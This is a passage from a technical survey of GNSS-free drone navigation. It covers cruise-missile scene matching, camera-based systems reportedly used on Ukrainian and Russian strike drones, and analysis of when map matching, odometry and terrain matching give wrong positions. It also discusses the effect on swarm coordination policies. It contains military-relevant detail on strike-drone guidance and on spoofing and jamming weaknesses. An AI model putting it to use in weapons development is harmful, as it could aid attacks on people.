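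On the flight with the largest drift, this reduced the typical error from 53 to 7 metres. In a test that deliberately started with a position about 32 metres wrong, the error fell to about 4 metres by the end. But on two competition flights the odometry was already accurate to within 8 or 9 metres, and the corrections made the position estimate slightly less accurate because each fix also has some error. The comparison is approximate because the competition allowed no GNSS, so the team had to reconstruct the true path from the odometry, camera and lidar recordings.

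### From cruise missiles to cheap drones

Comparing the ground with a stored map is a much older navigation method than small drones. In the 1950s, the American company Goodyear developed a missile guidance system that compared radar returns with a film recorded along the route. Digital versions entered service in the 1980s. Catherine Mignone's *Navigating Without GPS* (Belfer Center, 2026) dates Terrain Contour Matching (TERCOM), which uses ground heights, to 1983, and the Digital Scene Matching Area Correlator (DSMAC), which uses camera images on the Tomahawk cruise missile, to 1986.

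The Tomahawk missile already combined the methods this way. *Image Processing for Tomahawk Scene Matching*, a 1994 article by Irani and Christ, explains that the missile flew on inertial navigation and corrected the drift with TERCOM or GPS. DSMAC then gave the most precise fixes. To prepare DSMAC for a mission, analysts chose scenes along the route, reduced reconnaissance photographs of each scene to a coarse black-and-white pattern, and predicted how reliably the system would match it.

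In flight, DSMAC reduced its images to the same kind of pattern, tried every possible position on the map and counted the matching pixels. The position with the highest count could still be wrong, so one version took three images in a row and checked whether the distances between their matched positions fit the missile's measured motion. If at least two of the three were consistent, it used the best match, and otherwise it gave no fix.

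A later version could find the position even when no single image had a recognisable match. It shifted the results from successive images to allow for the missile's motion, then added them up, so that correct matches fell on the same spot and reinforced each other while false ones averaged out. For drones, *SASGeo* (2026) proposes a rule to reduce false fixes by withholding a fix when the evidence is ambiguous, but it has been tested only on synthetic data.

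Satellite images and elevation data now cover most of the world, and a computer that fits on a small drone can search them in flight. Mignone writes that modern systems run the same fundamental algorithm on ordinary hardware. The principle is the same, but neural networks now do much of the image processing and automate some of the work that Tomahawk analysts did by hand.

### Systems in use in 2026

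Ukraine uses several camera-based systems, and nearly all the public figures on them come from the makers. Vermeer, a New York company, makes the best-known Western one. According to DroneXL's *Vermeer Bets American Strike Drones Are Useless Without a GPS Replacement* (2026), the system compares images from ordinary and infrared cameras with maps loaded before the flight. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drones Use Vermeer Optical Navigation System* reports that it also includes inertial navigation, and that the company's founder, Brian Streem, said 40 to 50 drones carried it.

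Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site summarising a *New York Times Magazine* article, reports that Ukraine began fitting Vermeer's modules to long-range drones in the summer of 2025. The system reportedly works at up to 350 kilometres per hour. Streem and an associate spoke of several confirmed hits but gave no examples. Even confirmed hits would be weak evidence of accuracy without the number of drones that missed.

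The Ukrainian company Twist Robotics makes a system called OSCAR, which matches camera images to mapped landmarks and passes the position to the autopilot. NextGen Defense reports that the company claims an accuracy of roughly 20 metres by day, at night and in fog, and cites more than 500,000 kilometres of testing and operational data. Twenty metres is plausible in clear daylight because it is within the range Terlizzi and Fathian measured, but their flights provide no evidence for the claim about fog. The distance figure doesn't separate tests from missions or show how often the system lost its position.

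Ukraine's special forces use a simpler version as a backup. *When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves* (Axe, 2026) describes medium-range drones with a downward-looking camera and a stored database of the landscape. This is a form of map matching because it compares images rather than ground heights, though Axe and many news reports call it terrain matching.

Russia appears to be doing the same. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Reportedly Starts Using New Geran-5 Drone With Cruise Missile-Style Navigation* dates the first report of a Geran-5 attack drone with DSMAC-type navigation to 27 September 2026. In October, Serhii Beskrestnov, a defence technology adviser to Ukraine's president, said Russia had fitted optical navigation to the Geran-4 and Geran-5, according to NV's *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation* (2026). Murdoch (2026) reports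 in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that the stored images come from Google's maps. An expert quoted in UNN's *Нечутливі до РЕБ, але залежні від баз даних* (2026) thinks large-scale use depends on how quickly Russia can build its image database. These accounts all come from the Ukrainian side.

Camera-based navigation doesn't use satellite signals, so it can't be jammed or spoofed by radio. But a drone with a camera can still be spoofed if it defaults to satellite positions, as Russian weapons reportedly do. Protection therefore depends on how the drone's position estimator chooses between camera and satellite data.

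### The case for combining methods

Mignone's main argument in the Belfer Center paper is that the components are mature but the architecture that connects them is under-researched. Cameras fail under cloud, terrain matching does poorly over flat ground, magnetic navigation lacks good maps, and inertial navigation drifts. Since no single technique works everywhere, Mignone proposes a cascade in which the drone uses map matching when it can, falls back on terrain-referenced navigation and then magnetic navigation, and relies on inertial navigation alone when all three fail. Mignone criticises American procurement for specifying individual sensors, and calls for requirements that cover the whole system, including how it fails, and for systems to be in the field by 2027.

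Mignone built a browser simulation called loc8 to illustrate the idea. In one run, a drone flies 25 kilometres across Pratas Atoll in the South China Sea under complete cloud cover. Across 44 checkpoints, the camera provides no fixes, terrain matching provides 31 and magnetic navigation provides 10. The drone relies on inertial navigation at the other three. The median error is 21 metres.

These numbers come from a simulation that demonstrates only the switching between methods, so they are not evidence that the cascade would navigate well. The simulation gives each method a preset accuracy and, for terrain and magnetic fixes, a preset chance of success (about 78% for terrain). Mignone describes the accuracies as design targets rather than measurements. This matters on the chosen route because an atoll is mostly water and low reef, the kind of featureless surface on which Mignone says terrain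 matching does poorly.

The claim that no single technique suffices is much better supported, because each method depends on something the drone can't control, such as light or terrain relief. The claim about integration is more debatable. The Tomahawk combined three sources of position decades ago, and Berkane's tutorial covers a large body of research on combining sensors. A cascade is also only one way to combine them. It uses one source at a time, so its position estimate can jump when it switches from a method accurate to 6 metres to one accurate to 95. An estimator that weighs all the available sources changes more smoothly and can check them against each other. Both designs need a realistic error estimate for each method, since otherwise they would treat a false match reported with high confidence as a good fix.

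### Other alternatives

Some approaches protect satellite navigation instead of replacing it, and others use different signals.

| Approach | How it works | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened antennas | several antennas together suppress signals from the direction of an interfering transmitter | can suppress only a limited number of directions |
| Authenticated signals | a cryptographic signature shows that the navigation data are genuine | no protection against jamming, and little against rebroadcast signals |
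| Ground-based radio navigation | the receiver times signals from transmitters at known places | works only within range, and an enemy can jam or destroy the transmitters |
| Magnetic navigation | a sensor compares local variations in the Earth's magnetic field with a map | too few detailed maps, and the drone's own electronics disturb the sensor |

Hardened antennas and authenticated signals are the easiest options to add to an existing drone, because the estimator still receives an ordinary GNSS position. A better antenna may give only a temporary advantage, as the contest between Russia's Kometa antennas and Ukraine's Lima electronic warfare system shows.

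Ground-based systems such as eLoran use powerful low-frequency transmitters, whose signals are far harder to jam than satellite signals. A drone can also navigate by signals meant for other purposes, such as those from phone masts and television transmitters. The Belfer Center paper describes these as useful in cities but says the infrastructure may not survive a major war. It raises a similar concern about new navigation satellites in low orbits, which an anti-satellite attack could also destroy.

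Magnetic navigation works in darkness and over featureless sea, where cameras and terrain matching struggle. The Air Force Research Laboratory and MIT Lincoln Laboratory have demonstrated it on aircraft, but small drones have less room to keep the sensor away from motors and wiring. A Ukrainian adviser says Russia is now studying the method for drones (Stanovych, 2026, *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground*). Quantum inertial sensors could drift far less than conventional ones and already work on large vehicles, but Mignone expects them to take another five to ten years to reach small platforms.

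## When do cameras, inertial sensors and terrain maps give wrong positions?

Snow, darkness and flat ground affect cameras and altimeters, though jamming and spoofing don't. Many camera-based methods also depend on neural networks, which are vulnerable to distribution shift, as learned flight policies are. A network trained to match drone images of cities with summer satellite images may fail over winter fields, even if the camera works and the map is accurate.

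As Liu, Ren and Chen explain in *DiffusionUavLoc* (2025), a drone usually views the ground from a low height and at an angle, while a satellite image shows it from straight above, often in another season or under different light. The program comparing the two images may find too few features to match, or it may choose the wrong place because that place looks more like the drone's image than the right one does. Even when it finds the right place, it may miscalculate the drone's position because it assumes the wrong shape for the ground.

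### Familiar and unfamiliar ground

The dataset ViLD shows how badly a network can do on ground unlike its training data. For *Beyond Paired Data* (2025), Amadei, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues flew an ultralight aircraft carrying a drone's camera along typical drone routes over France. The first flight covered about 75 kilometres at an average height of 571 metres. Fields made up 76% of the ground, forest 17% and buildings less than 0.2%. For each of 30,909 images, the programs searched 225,290 reference images from a strip 1.4 kilometres wide along the route.

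The table gives the share of images for which a program's first choice lay within 100 or 500 metres of the true position. "Tuned" means the network was trained further on ViLD's own drone images.

| Network | Untuned, 100 m | Tuned, 100 m | Untuned, 500 m | Tuned, 500 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAC | 0.8% | 48.6% | 13.8% | 93.3% |
| FSRA | 1.1% | 37.2% | 14.4% | 91.4% |
| EigenPlaces | 11.4% | 39.8% | 58.5% | 82.0% |
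| MixVPR | 14.2% | 42.2% | 76.1% | 83.1% |

DAC and FSRA specialise in matching drone and satellite images, yet without tuning they did far worse than EigenPlaces and MixVPR, which were designed for ground-level photographs. DAC did much better on AnyVisLoc, a dataset of 18,000 low-altitude drone images from 15 Chinese cities. In *Exploring the best way for UAV visual localization* (Ye, Teng and colleagues, 2025), it ranked the correct piece of map first for 58.3% of the test images without any training on that dataset.

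The two tests use different definitions of a correct answer and may use different versions of DAC, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a drop from 58% to below 1%. The DAC model in the AnyVisLoc test had trained on University-1652, a dataset of university buildings. AnyVisLoc contains many towns, campuses and landmarks, while ViLD has almost no buildings. A good score on one unfamiliar dataset is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on another.

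Amadei and colleagues also trained a network called CAEVL without any drone images. They blurred, rotated, darkened and brightened the reference images to imitate a drone's camera, then reduced them to outlines. CAEVL's first choice was within 100 metres for 49.7% of images, slightly better than the tuned DAC. Without the outline step, the figure fell to 28.9%. CAEVL had the advantage of training on map images of the flight area. An operator who knows the route could train it the same way before a mission, but a drone that strays off the route would lose this advantage.

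### Season and snow

In winter, crops and leaves disappear and snow hides the edges of roads and fields, so a program that compares colours loses much of the information it needs. *Road Similarity-Based BEV-Satellite Image Matching for UGV Localization* (2025) measured this on a ground vehicle over a total of 5.2 kilometres. When the program matched colours directly with a satellite map, the position error rose from 8.39 metres in summer to 18.58 in winter. The winter error was 3.83 metres when the program first converted both images into maps of how road-like each point was. A drone might gain less from this method, because roads are harder to recognise from the air if snow covers them completely.

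Matching by layout instead of appearance can also help. *VISTA* (Shafferman, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) uses a general-purpose network to outline objects in the drone's video, then maps their estimated positions. It searches for a group of objects whose distances from one another agree with those on an earlier map. Two trees that are 14 metres apart on one map must be about 14 metres apart on the other, whatever their colour. On datasets with seasonal changes and slanted views, the method found up to 69% more of the correct matches than the other methods tested.

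The building-based method by Terlizzi and Fathian also relies on layout. Six of their seven flights near Denver were made without snow on the ground, and the seventh several days after a snowfall, with moderate snow remaining. The program found the right place on that flight too when it searched within 6 kilometres, an area with 64,662 buildings. One flight over patchy snow doesn't show whether the method works when fresh snow covers the roofs as well as the ground.

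### Night and thermal cameras

An ordinary camera records too little detail on a dark night, so some systems use a thermal camera. It measures heat instead of reflected light, so a road that is darker than the surrounding soil in a satellite image may be brighter in a thermal one. The network that matches the two images has to learn which boundaries appear in both.

*Structure-Aware Matching for Robust UAV Thermal-to-Satellite Geo-Localization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares fourteen methods on Boson-nighttime, a dataset from six real night flights, mostly over desert. Three flights were used for training and validation and the other three for testing, so the test ground was new to the networks. A result counted as correct if the method's first choice was within 50 metres of the true position. The methods were correct between 52.2% and 93.6% of the time, and the paper's own method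 scored highest.

The same methods mostly did better on a second thermal dataset with more roads, sports fields and farmland. ResNet-18, a simple network, rose from 63.2% to 93.1%, and the group's method rose from 93.6% to 97.0%. This fits the idea that clear boundaries matter more than daylight, although the datasets also differ in size and in how their makers prepared the images. The desert images are sections of a large thermal map assembled from many frames, so they are probably cleaner than live camera images.

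Thermal images also lose much of their contrast around dawn and dusk, when different materials pass through similar temperatures. The desert flights took place between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m.

### Fog

Fog scatters light, so contrast falls with distance. A common approximation for the share of contrast left after $d$ metres is

$$e^{-3.9\,d/V}$$

where $V$ is the visibility. If visibility is 500 metres, a drone looking straight down from 100 metres still gets 46% of the contrast, and one at 300 metres gets about 10%. A slanted view makes the path through the fog longer. From 100 metres up, a camera pointing 30 degrees below the horizon looks through 200 metres of fog and gets 21%.

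The measured results for fog come from simulation. *PiLoT* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the drone's video with views rendered from a 3D map. Its test set, SynthCity-6, contains 54,000 computer-generated images with fog, darkness and other conditions. The method placed 99.9% of the images within 5 metres and 5 degrees of the true position and orientation. In a separate comparison, training with varied synthetic weather and light raised the share of results within 1 metre and 1 degree from 63.5% to 84.3%.

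The training and test images came from closely related simulators, so the synthetic fog was barely a distribution shift for the network. Cheng and colleagues expect dense fog to make the method less accurate.

### Height and viewing angle

When a drone descends, its camera sees a smaller area of ground in more detail. In ViLD, Amadei and colleagues cut the reference images to match the average flight height of 571 metres, so an image taken from 300 metres covers only about half the width of its reference image. CAEVL handled descents of 100 to 200 metres but did worse on larger ones, and many of its longer failures coincided with large drops in height. But leaving out all images taken below 500 metres barely changed the overall scores, so changes in height can't explain most of the errors.

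The camera's viewing angle affects both recognition and geometry. AnyVisLoc includes camera angles from 20 to 90 degrees below the horizon. In the test by Ye and colleagues, a traditional method that slides one image over the other and compares brightness ranked the correct piece of map first for 0.3% of images, while the best network, CAMP, did so for 62.4%. Their best complete system located 74.1% of images within 5 metres.

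The geometry goes wrong when a program treats uneven ground as flat. If a roof is $H$ metres above the assumed ground and the camera sees it at an angle $\varphi$ below the horizon, the program places the roof too far away by

$$\frac{H}{\tan\varphi}$$

For a roof 20 metres high, the error is zero when the camera is directly above, 20 metres when it looks down at 45 degrees below the horizontal, and 55 metres at 20 degrees below. Points at different heights shift by different amounts, so no single camera position fits them all.

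Ye, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *DSM-Free UAV Visual Localization via Latent-Depth Variable Projection and Structure-Adaptive Coupling*, measured the effect on AnyVisLoc, giving each method the correct piece of map and the same matching points. With a detailed height map, 97.2% of estimated positions were within 5 metres of the true position, compared with 66.2% when the program assumed flat ground.

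The paper's own method needs no height map. It treats each point's distance from the camera as unknown and finds the camera position from which the lines of sight pass through the points on the flat map. This works well only if the points vary in height. Over flat ground, tilting the camera and moving it sideways have almost the same effect on the image, so the program can't separate them. In one farmland image, the method's error was 11.7 metres, compared with 1 metre when the ground was assumed to be flat.

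A second network therefore estimates the shape of the scene, and the program assumes flat ground if at least half the points lie on one plane. The combination located 88.4% of images to within 5 metres, but it sometimes misclassified farmland, and in one mixed scene it did about 3.4 percentage points worse than always assuming flat ground. Distribution shift can also degrade the second network.

### Fields that look alike

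Over farmland, a sharp image with plenty of edges may still match many places. In ViLD, for example, even after tuning, DAC's first choice was within 100 metres of the true position for 48.6% of images, but at least one of its first five choices was that close for 74.7%. For about a quarter of images, then, DAC found the right area but ranked a wrong one above it.

*SASGeo* separates two properties of a landmark. A straight road is stable, since it will probably still be there next year, but it is not very distinctive. A bridge next to an unusual junction is both. The proposed weight for each feature is its stability multiplied by

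$$-\ln P$$

where $P$ is the probability of finding a similar arrangement elsewhere. An arrangement found in one place out of ten gets a factor of 2.3, and one found in a thousand gets 6.9.

The test used 220 synthetic map searches with deliberately similar wrong answers. Comparing summaries of each place's features, without their exact layout, found the right answer in 58.6% of searches. Comparing the layout raised this to 94.5–95.5%. The weights for stability made no measurable difference, perhaps because layout alone already solved nearly all the cases. Real fields could be harder, because neighbouring ones often share a layout.

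### Old maps and destroyed buildings

Even a recent map may show buildings that no longer exist. The benchmark UAVD4L-2yr pairs drone flights in Changsha, China, with a 3D map made two years earlier. PiLoT had a median position error of 0.92 metres on this benchmark, and 97.9% of its results were within 5 metres and 5 degrees of the true position and orientation. It started from a position that could be off by up to 10 metres, so it didn't have to search the whole map.

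Other programs lost track of their position far more often. *PiLoT v2* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) restarted a program from the true position whenever its error exceeded 20 metres or 20 degrees. Over about 6,300 images, the number of restarts ranged from 0 for the paper's own program to 342, or one for every 18 images. A real drone would not know its true position and so could not restart from it, which means a single error of that size could be permanent.

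The age of the map doesn't explain all the restarts. One program needed 232 restarts on UAVD4L-2yr but 2,399 on UAVScenes, which wasn't built to test old maps and has about three times as many images. Another program needed 342 on UAVD4L-2yr and 64 on UAVScenes. The choice of matching network also matters, since replacing it cut the 342 restarts to 14.

War changes the ground much more than two ordinary years do. Dietrich, Peters and colleagues (2024), in *An open-source tool for mapping war destruction at scale in Ukraine*, used satellite radar to estimate building damage across the country. By February 2024, more than 400,000 buildings, about 2.7% of the total, had probably been damaged. The threshold used to detect damage also flagged 2.7% of undamaged test points, so false alarms could make up much of the national figure. Some local estimates are far above that rate, at 42.6% of buildings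 in the Bakhmut municipality, 29.0% in Marinka and 25.0% in Popasna.

Terlizzi and Fathian's program matches buildings by looking up groups of triangles, each usually involving six buildings. As a rough estimate, if 42.6% of buildings had disappeared at random, all six would remain in only $0.574^6$, or 3.6%, of cases. The real share could be much higher, because damage doesn't always change a building's outline and tends to occur in clusters. The program also needs only enough intact groups to outvote the false ones.

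Shelling also leaves craters and rubble that aren't on the map. Fire can erase the boundary between a field and a wood, and a flood can hide roads and create new shorelines. Even if enough features remain for the program to find the right place, an old height map may still include a building that has collapsed. The program then assigns the wrong height to the matching points, which causes the same kind of error as assuming flat ground.

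The SASGeo test simulated outdated maps, with up to a 32% chance that a feature had changed, but its maps were synthetic. ViLD covers France, AnyVisLoc covers Chinese cities and UAVD4L-2yr covers Changsha, so none of these benchmarks contains terrain damaged by the war in Ukraine.

### No position or a wrong one

When a program finds no match, the effect on the rest of the system is much like that of jamming. The state estimator continues by dead reckoning, and its stated uncertainty grows. A confident wrong match is more like spoofing, because the estimator receives a complete position with a small stated error.

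In one example from AnyVisLoc, Ye and colleagues calculated a drone image's position from each of the four map pieces that a network had ranked highest. The errors were 1.4, 2.1, 649 and 3.8 metres. The third piece overlapped too little with the drone's view, yet the network ranked it above the fourth, which gave a good position.

Suppose the estimator's prediction is uncertain by 40 metres, the program reports an accuracy of 5 metres, and the gate is set at five standard deviations. The estimator then accepts positions up to about 200 metres from its prediction.

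| Uncertainty of the prediction | Error of the match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 649 m | rejected |
| 40 m | 150 m | accepted, estimate moves 148 m |
| 150 m | 649 m | accepted, estimate moves 648 m |

A match one field away can pass the check immediately, and after a long stretch without fixes even the 649-metre error passes. How far a wrong match shifts the position estimate depends on both the size of the error and the accuracy the program reports. If the program had reported an uncertainty of 100 metres for the match that was 150 metres off, the estimate would have moved by only about 21 metres. A learned policy that receives the shifted estimate is no better able to detect the error than it would be under spoofing.

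Some programs always output a position. *SatFix* gives the most probable position on its map, even when that probability is low. It was tested on synthetic drone views from Google Earth, at 839 locations absent from its training. With one view per location, 52% of its positions were within 50 metres of the truth, and the median error was 45.66 metres. Using nine views reduced the median error to 21.96 metres.

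Searching only near the estimated position helps as long as that estimate is roughly right. In night tests over desert by Liu, Wang and colleagues, the IFALNet method matched 64.7% of images correctly when it searched the whole map and 97.2% when it searched within 512 metres. However, the test centred the search on the drone's true position. If spoofing has moved the estimate by 2 kilometres, the right place lies outside the search area, and any match inside it is false.

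Another check compares successive positions with the drone's measured motion. False matches often jump from place to place, whereas a spoofed position usually moves smoothly. In ViLD, CAEVL's errors of more than 100 metres lasted 2.37 images on average, or less than half a second. This is only slightly longer than the average of about two images expected if half the results were wrong at random. A check over several seconds could remove many of these errors, although failures during descents lasted longer than the average. The check would also miss a constant error, such as one from a misaligned map.

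SASGeo proposes a rule for deciding whether to use a match. If a false position costs $C_F$ and rejecting a good one costs $C_R$, the program should accept a match only when the probability that it is false is below

$$\frac{C_R}{C_F+C_R}$$

If a false position is 19 times as harmful, the limit is 5%. A stricter limit leaves fewer false positions but also fewer fixes, so dead reckoning has to cover longer gaps.

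The rule works only if the probability is accurate. Suppose a program has learned from summer images that matches with a certain score are wrong 2% of the time. Over snow, matches with the same score might be wrong 30% of the time, and the program would still accept them. The SASGeo test used the difference between the best and second-best scores as a stand-in for confidence, but didn't check how that difference relates to the actual error rate.

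An independent measurement is less affected by this problem. PiLoT v2 adds the direction of gravity and the distance to the ground from a single laser beam. On UAVD4L-2yr, it needed 12 restarts with gravity alone and none when it also used the laser, while the median error fell from 2.19 to 1.58 metres. Snow or poor light may cause errors in the image network, but a laser range that doesn't match the height map can still reveal a wrong position. The laser helps much less over flat ground, because the height is nearly the same at every candidate position.

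### Visual-inertial odometry

Visual-inertial odometry needs no map, so outdated maps don't affect it, but it needs fixed features it can follow from one image to the next. Smooth snow has few. *One year in a forest* (2026) compared three camera-based methods on summer and winter recordings from a vehicle in a subarctic forest. One of them, cuVSLAM, found fewer than 50 features per image on average in winter, and its relative drift exceeded 7%. Flat, featureless snow was the main source of drift for all three methods. Ploughed roads, where the snow is less uniform, caused fewer problems.

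The result comes from ground level, where trees and snowbanks are often in view. A drone camera pointed straight down at an open snowfield may capture even less detail. Werner and colleagues' low-altitude drone flights had less drift, but they used different vehicles and routes, so a direct comparison is unreliable.

Water causes a different error, because it has visible features that move. If the program tracks foam on a river that flows at 1 metre per second and treats it as fixed, its estimate of the drone's speed can be wrong by 1 metre per second, which adds up to a position error of 60 metres after a minute. Reflections also shift as the drone moves. A program can discard features that move differently from the rest, but this fails when most of the image is water.

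In the dark, cameras use longer exposures, which blur the image whenever the drone turns. With a focal length of 800 pixels, a turn of 90 degrees per second smears the image by about 13 pixels during a 0.01-second exposure. Vibration also blurs images and can corrupt accelerometer readings. If a motor vibrates at 205 cycles per second and the software reads the accelerometer 200 times a second without filtering, the vibration appears as a slow oscillation of five cycles per second, which the estimator may treat as real motion. Soft mounts and filters reduce this problem, but worn propellers can bring it back.

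Distances are harder to measure when a drone flies high over flat ground. At a height $Z$ and a focal length of $f$ in pixels, an error of one pixel corresponds to $Z/f$ metres on the ground. For the same camera, that is about 13 centimetres at 100 metres and 1.25 metres at 1,000 metres. At 1,000 metres, a tilt of 0.1 degrees also shifts the centre of the image as much as a sideways movement of 1.75 metres. Tilt and sideways movement look different mainly towards the edges of the image, so the program relies heavily on its gyroscopes to tell them apart.

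A drone with one camera can also misjudge scale. The accelerometer provides the scale only when the drone speeds up, slows down or turns. In steady, straight flight, its readings barely depend on speed, so errors in the estimated scale can grow. Measuring the height above the ground with a laser or radar altimeter largely removes this problem over flat land.

Cheng and colleagues measured how often tracking fails in flight, using a method without inertial sensors. The method followed features from image to image and corrected its position against the 3D map once a second. It produced a position for only 66.7% of images from the real flights of UAVD4L-2yr, and for 38.4% of the synthetic images with varied weather and light. Inertial sensors could bridge short gaps, but drift would build up again during longer ones.

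### Learned inertial odometry

Some systems train a network to estimate speed or movement from accelerometer and gyroscope readings alone. The network learns patterns in how one vehicle moves, which can reduce the drift of ordinary inertial navigation. These patterns may change with the airframe, the load or the style of flying.

Air resistance slows a multirotor drone in proportion to its speed through the air, and the accelerometer measures this deceleration. In a simplified example, the network has learned that a reading of 1.8 metres per second squared means a speed of 6 metres per second. If the drone then carries a load that increases its mass by half, the air resistance at 6 metres per second produces a reading of only 1.2. The network estimates a speed of 4 metres per second, and the estimated position is wrong by 120 metres after a minute.

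Wind has a similar effect, because air resistance depends on speed through the air, not over the ground. A drone drifting with a steady wind of 5 metres per second moves 300 metres in a minute, but its accelerometers give the same readings as in calm air. The network can also estimate speed wrongly during manoeuvres that were not in its training data. For example, if it was trained mostly on gentle turns, it may mistake a steep dive for a familiar movement.

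A network trained on several airframes, loads and winds would learn that the same reading can correspond to several speeds. It could then report a larger uncertainty, but it still couldn't determine the speed without other information. A useful test would therefore exclude at least one airframe and one type of manoeuvre from training, and measure the reported uncertainty as well as the error.

### Flat land

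Terrain-referenced navigation works in darkness and is less affected by the season, but it needs ground whose height changes. If the measured height has an error of $\sigma_h$ and the ground has a slope $s$, a single measurement fixes the position along the slope to within about

$$\frac{\sigma_h}{s}$$

The table uses a height error of 3 metres. The last column gives the number of independent measurements needed to reduce the position error to 30 metres, given that random errors shrink with the square root of that number.

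| Slope | Position error from one measurement | Measurements needed for 30 m |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 m | 1 |
| 1% | 300 m | 100 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 m | 10,000 |

On completely level ground, no number of measurements helps, because the map gives the same height at every position. Even on a gentle slope, the numbers in the last column are optimistic, since neighbouring measurements often share a map error. Averaging doesn't remove a constant barometer error either. On a uniform 1% slope, a barometer that reads 5 metres too high shifts the calculated position by 500 metres. Over varied hills, the software can separate the barometer's error from the position because the two affect the height profile differently.

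The stored map also limits accuracy. Ye and colleagues note that a widely used global height map has one value about every 30 metres. Small ditches and banks, which might be the only relief on a plain, mostly disappear at that resolution. Deep snow, a flood or a dense tree canopy can also change the height the altimeter measures.

Werner and colleagues avoided part of this problem by matching buildings and trees. That works over a village on a plain, but an open field has neither, and shelling or fire can destroy them elsewhere.

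These failures often coincide. Over a flat, snow-covered field, map matching finds few landmarks and visual odometry finds few features to track. The height profile is also almost uniform, so switching from map matching to terrain matching, as in Mignone's cascade, would help little. The drone would have to rely on magnetic or inertial navigation until it reached ground with more features.

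## Does a coordination policy still work when its navigation source changes?

When a group of drones switches from GNSS to cameras or inertial sensors, its policy still receives coordinates in metres, but their errors behave differently. No published experiment appears to have trained a group on one navigation source and then flown it on another. The nearest evidence comes from a single drone flown on two sources, from simulated groups with noisy positions, and from groups that flew without GNSS throughout. The policies in these studies usually still work with random errors, but almost nobody has tested them on drones whose position estimates slowly drift apart.

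### Errors missing from training

A simulator typically gives the policy exact positions, or exact positions plus a small random error that changes at every step. Other navigation sources make different errors.

| Error | Typical cause | Effect on the calculated separation |
|---|---|---|
| Slow drift | dead reckoning | error grows with distance flown |
| Error that persists | misaligned map, repeated false match | wrong by a similar amount for seconds or minutes |
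| Jump | a map fix after a long stretch of drift | a neighbour seems to leap sideways |
| Gap | no usable fix over fields or snow | drift continues uncorrected |
| Different origins or axes | each drone starts its own odometry | constant error, plus one that grows with distance from the start |

A simple model of odometry covers the drift and the different origins. If a drone starts at $p_0$ and is now at $p$, it reports

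$$\hat{p} = p_0 + e + (1+s)\,R(\theta)\,(p-p_0)$$

where $e$ is the error in its recorded starting point, $s$ the error in scale, and $R(\theta)$ a rotation by the heading error $\theta$. Real drift is less regular, but the model shows how two drones come to disagree.

Drones A and B again fly north, with B 20 metres east of A. Their headings are wrong by 0.57 degrees in opposite directions. After 2 kilometres, each reported position is 20 metres off to the side, a drift of 1% of the distance flown. The calculated separation is wrong by 40 metres, so B appears to be either 60 metres east of A or 20 metres west of it. Opposite errors are the worst case. If the errors are in random directions, the typical (root-mean-square) error in the separation is 28 metres.

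Ordinary GNSS errors do much less harm here, because they partly cancel between neighbouring drones. Odometry errors can cancel too. If two drones with the same compass error fly the same route, they drift the same way, and their separation stays almost correct. But errors from each drone's own camera, gyroscopes and view of the ground are largely independent, so they mostly don't cancel.

The policy also reacts to the drift long before the 2-kilometre mark. When the drones fly at 20 metres per second, each reported position drifts sideways at 0.2 metres per second. If this drift makes A and B appear to move apart, a policy that holds their reported spacing at 20 metres brings them together at 0.4 metres per second. They meet after 50 seconds, 1 kilometre into the flight, while their observations still show them 20 metres apart.

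A correction can also cause trouble. Suppose A gets a good map fix after 2 kilometres and B doesn't. The error in their separation falls from 40 metres to 20, but A's reported position jumps 20 metres in one step. At ten steps per second, that jump looks like a speed of 200 metres per second to a policy with a memory of earlier positions. The state estimator can spread the correction over several seconds, but until it finishes, the policy uses positions that are known to be wrong.

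### Why random noise is an easy test

Brief errors do less harm than lasting ones of the same size, and a simple model shows how much less. Suppose a policy removes a fraction $k$ of the apparent spacing error at each step. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and a correlation of $a$ from one step to the next, the real spacing varies with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{k}{2-k}\cdot\frac{1+(1-k)\,a}{1-(1-k)\,a}}$$

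The table uses $k = 0.1$ and a measurement error of 10 metres.

| Correlation between steps | Resulting error in the real spacing |
|---|---|
| 0 (new error every step) | 2.3 m |
| 0.9 | 7.1 m |
| 0.99 | 9.6 m |
| 1 (constant error) | 10 m |

A policy that passes a test with 10 metres of fresh noise at every step has therefore handled a disturbance of about 2 metres. At ten steps per second, a correlation of 0.99 between successive steps makes an error fade over roughly ten seconds, which is still short compared with how long odometry drift lasts.

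### One drone, two navigation sources

The most direct test of a changed navigation source used one drone. In *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning*, Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in simulation to fly around obstacles to a goal. The policy receives a depth image from a stereo camera and the vector to the goal, and it outputs speeds and a turn rate. They added random noise of about 2% to the position during training. They then flew the policy outdoors on a commercial drone over distances of about 25 metres, with visual-inertial odometry in 18 flights and GNSS in six.

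No flight hit an obstacle, but the drone stopped an average of 2.27 metres from the goal with odometry, compared with 0.81 metres with GNSS. In every odometry flight, the navigation device's estimate placed the drone within 1 metre of the goal. Dutta and colleagues judged success by the position source in use, so they counted all 18 flights as successes, even though the odometry flights missed the goal by an average of more than twice the 1-metre limit. The policy steered to the goal as it had learned to, but the offset in the odometry position shifted where the drone stopped.

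The comparison exaggerates the difference if the drone's starting direction was slightly wrong. In the odometry flights, the goal was set relative to the direction the drone faced at take-off, while in the GNSS flights it was a fixed latitude and longitude. A 5-degree error in the starting direction would by itself cause a miss of 2.2 metres after 25 metres. But GNSS measurements also showed the odometry drifting by up to 3 metres, so an error in the starting direction is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

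A miss of 2 metres is usually harmless for one drone with a camera. But two drones that each drift 3 metres in opposite directions over a flight of only 25 metres would misjudge their separation by 6 metres.

### Noise tests on simulated groups

Three simulation studies from 2026 tested groups of drones with degraded position data. In *Rigidity-Based Multi-UAV Trajectory Optimization for Rapid Cooperative Emergency Target Localization*, Lee and Seo (2026) simulated two drones that locate an emergency caller's phone by its signal strength. A learned policy turns each drone by up to 20 degrees once a second. They define search time as the time by which 80% of 1,000 simulated searches have placed the phone within 50 metres of its true position.

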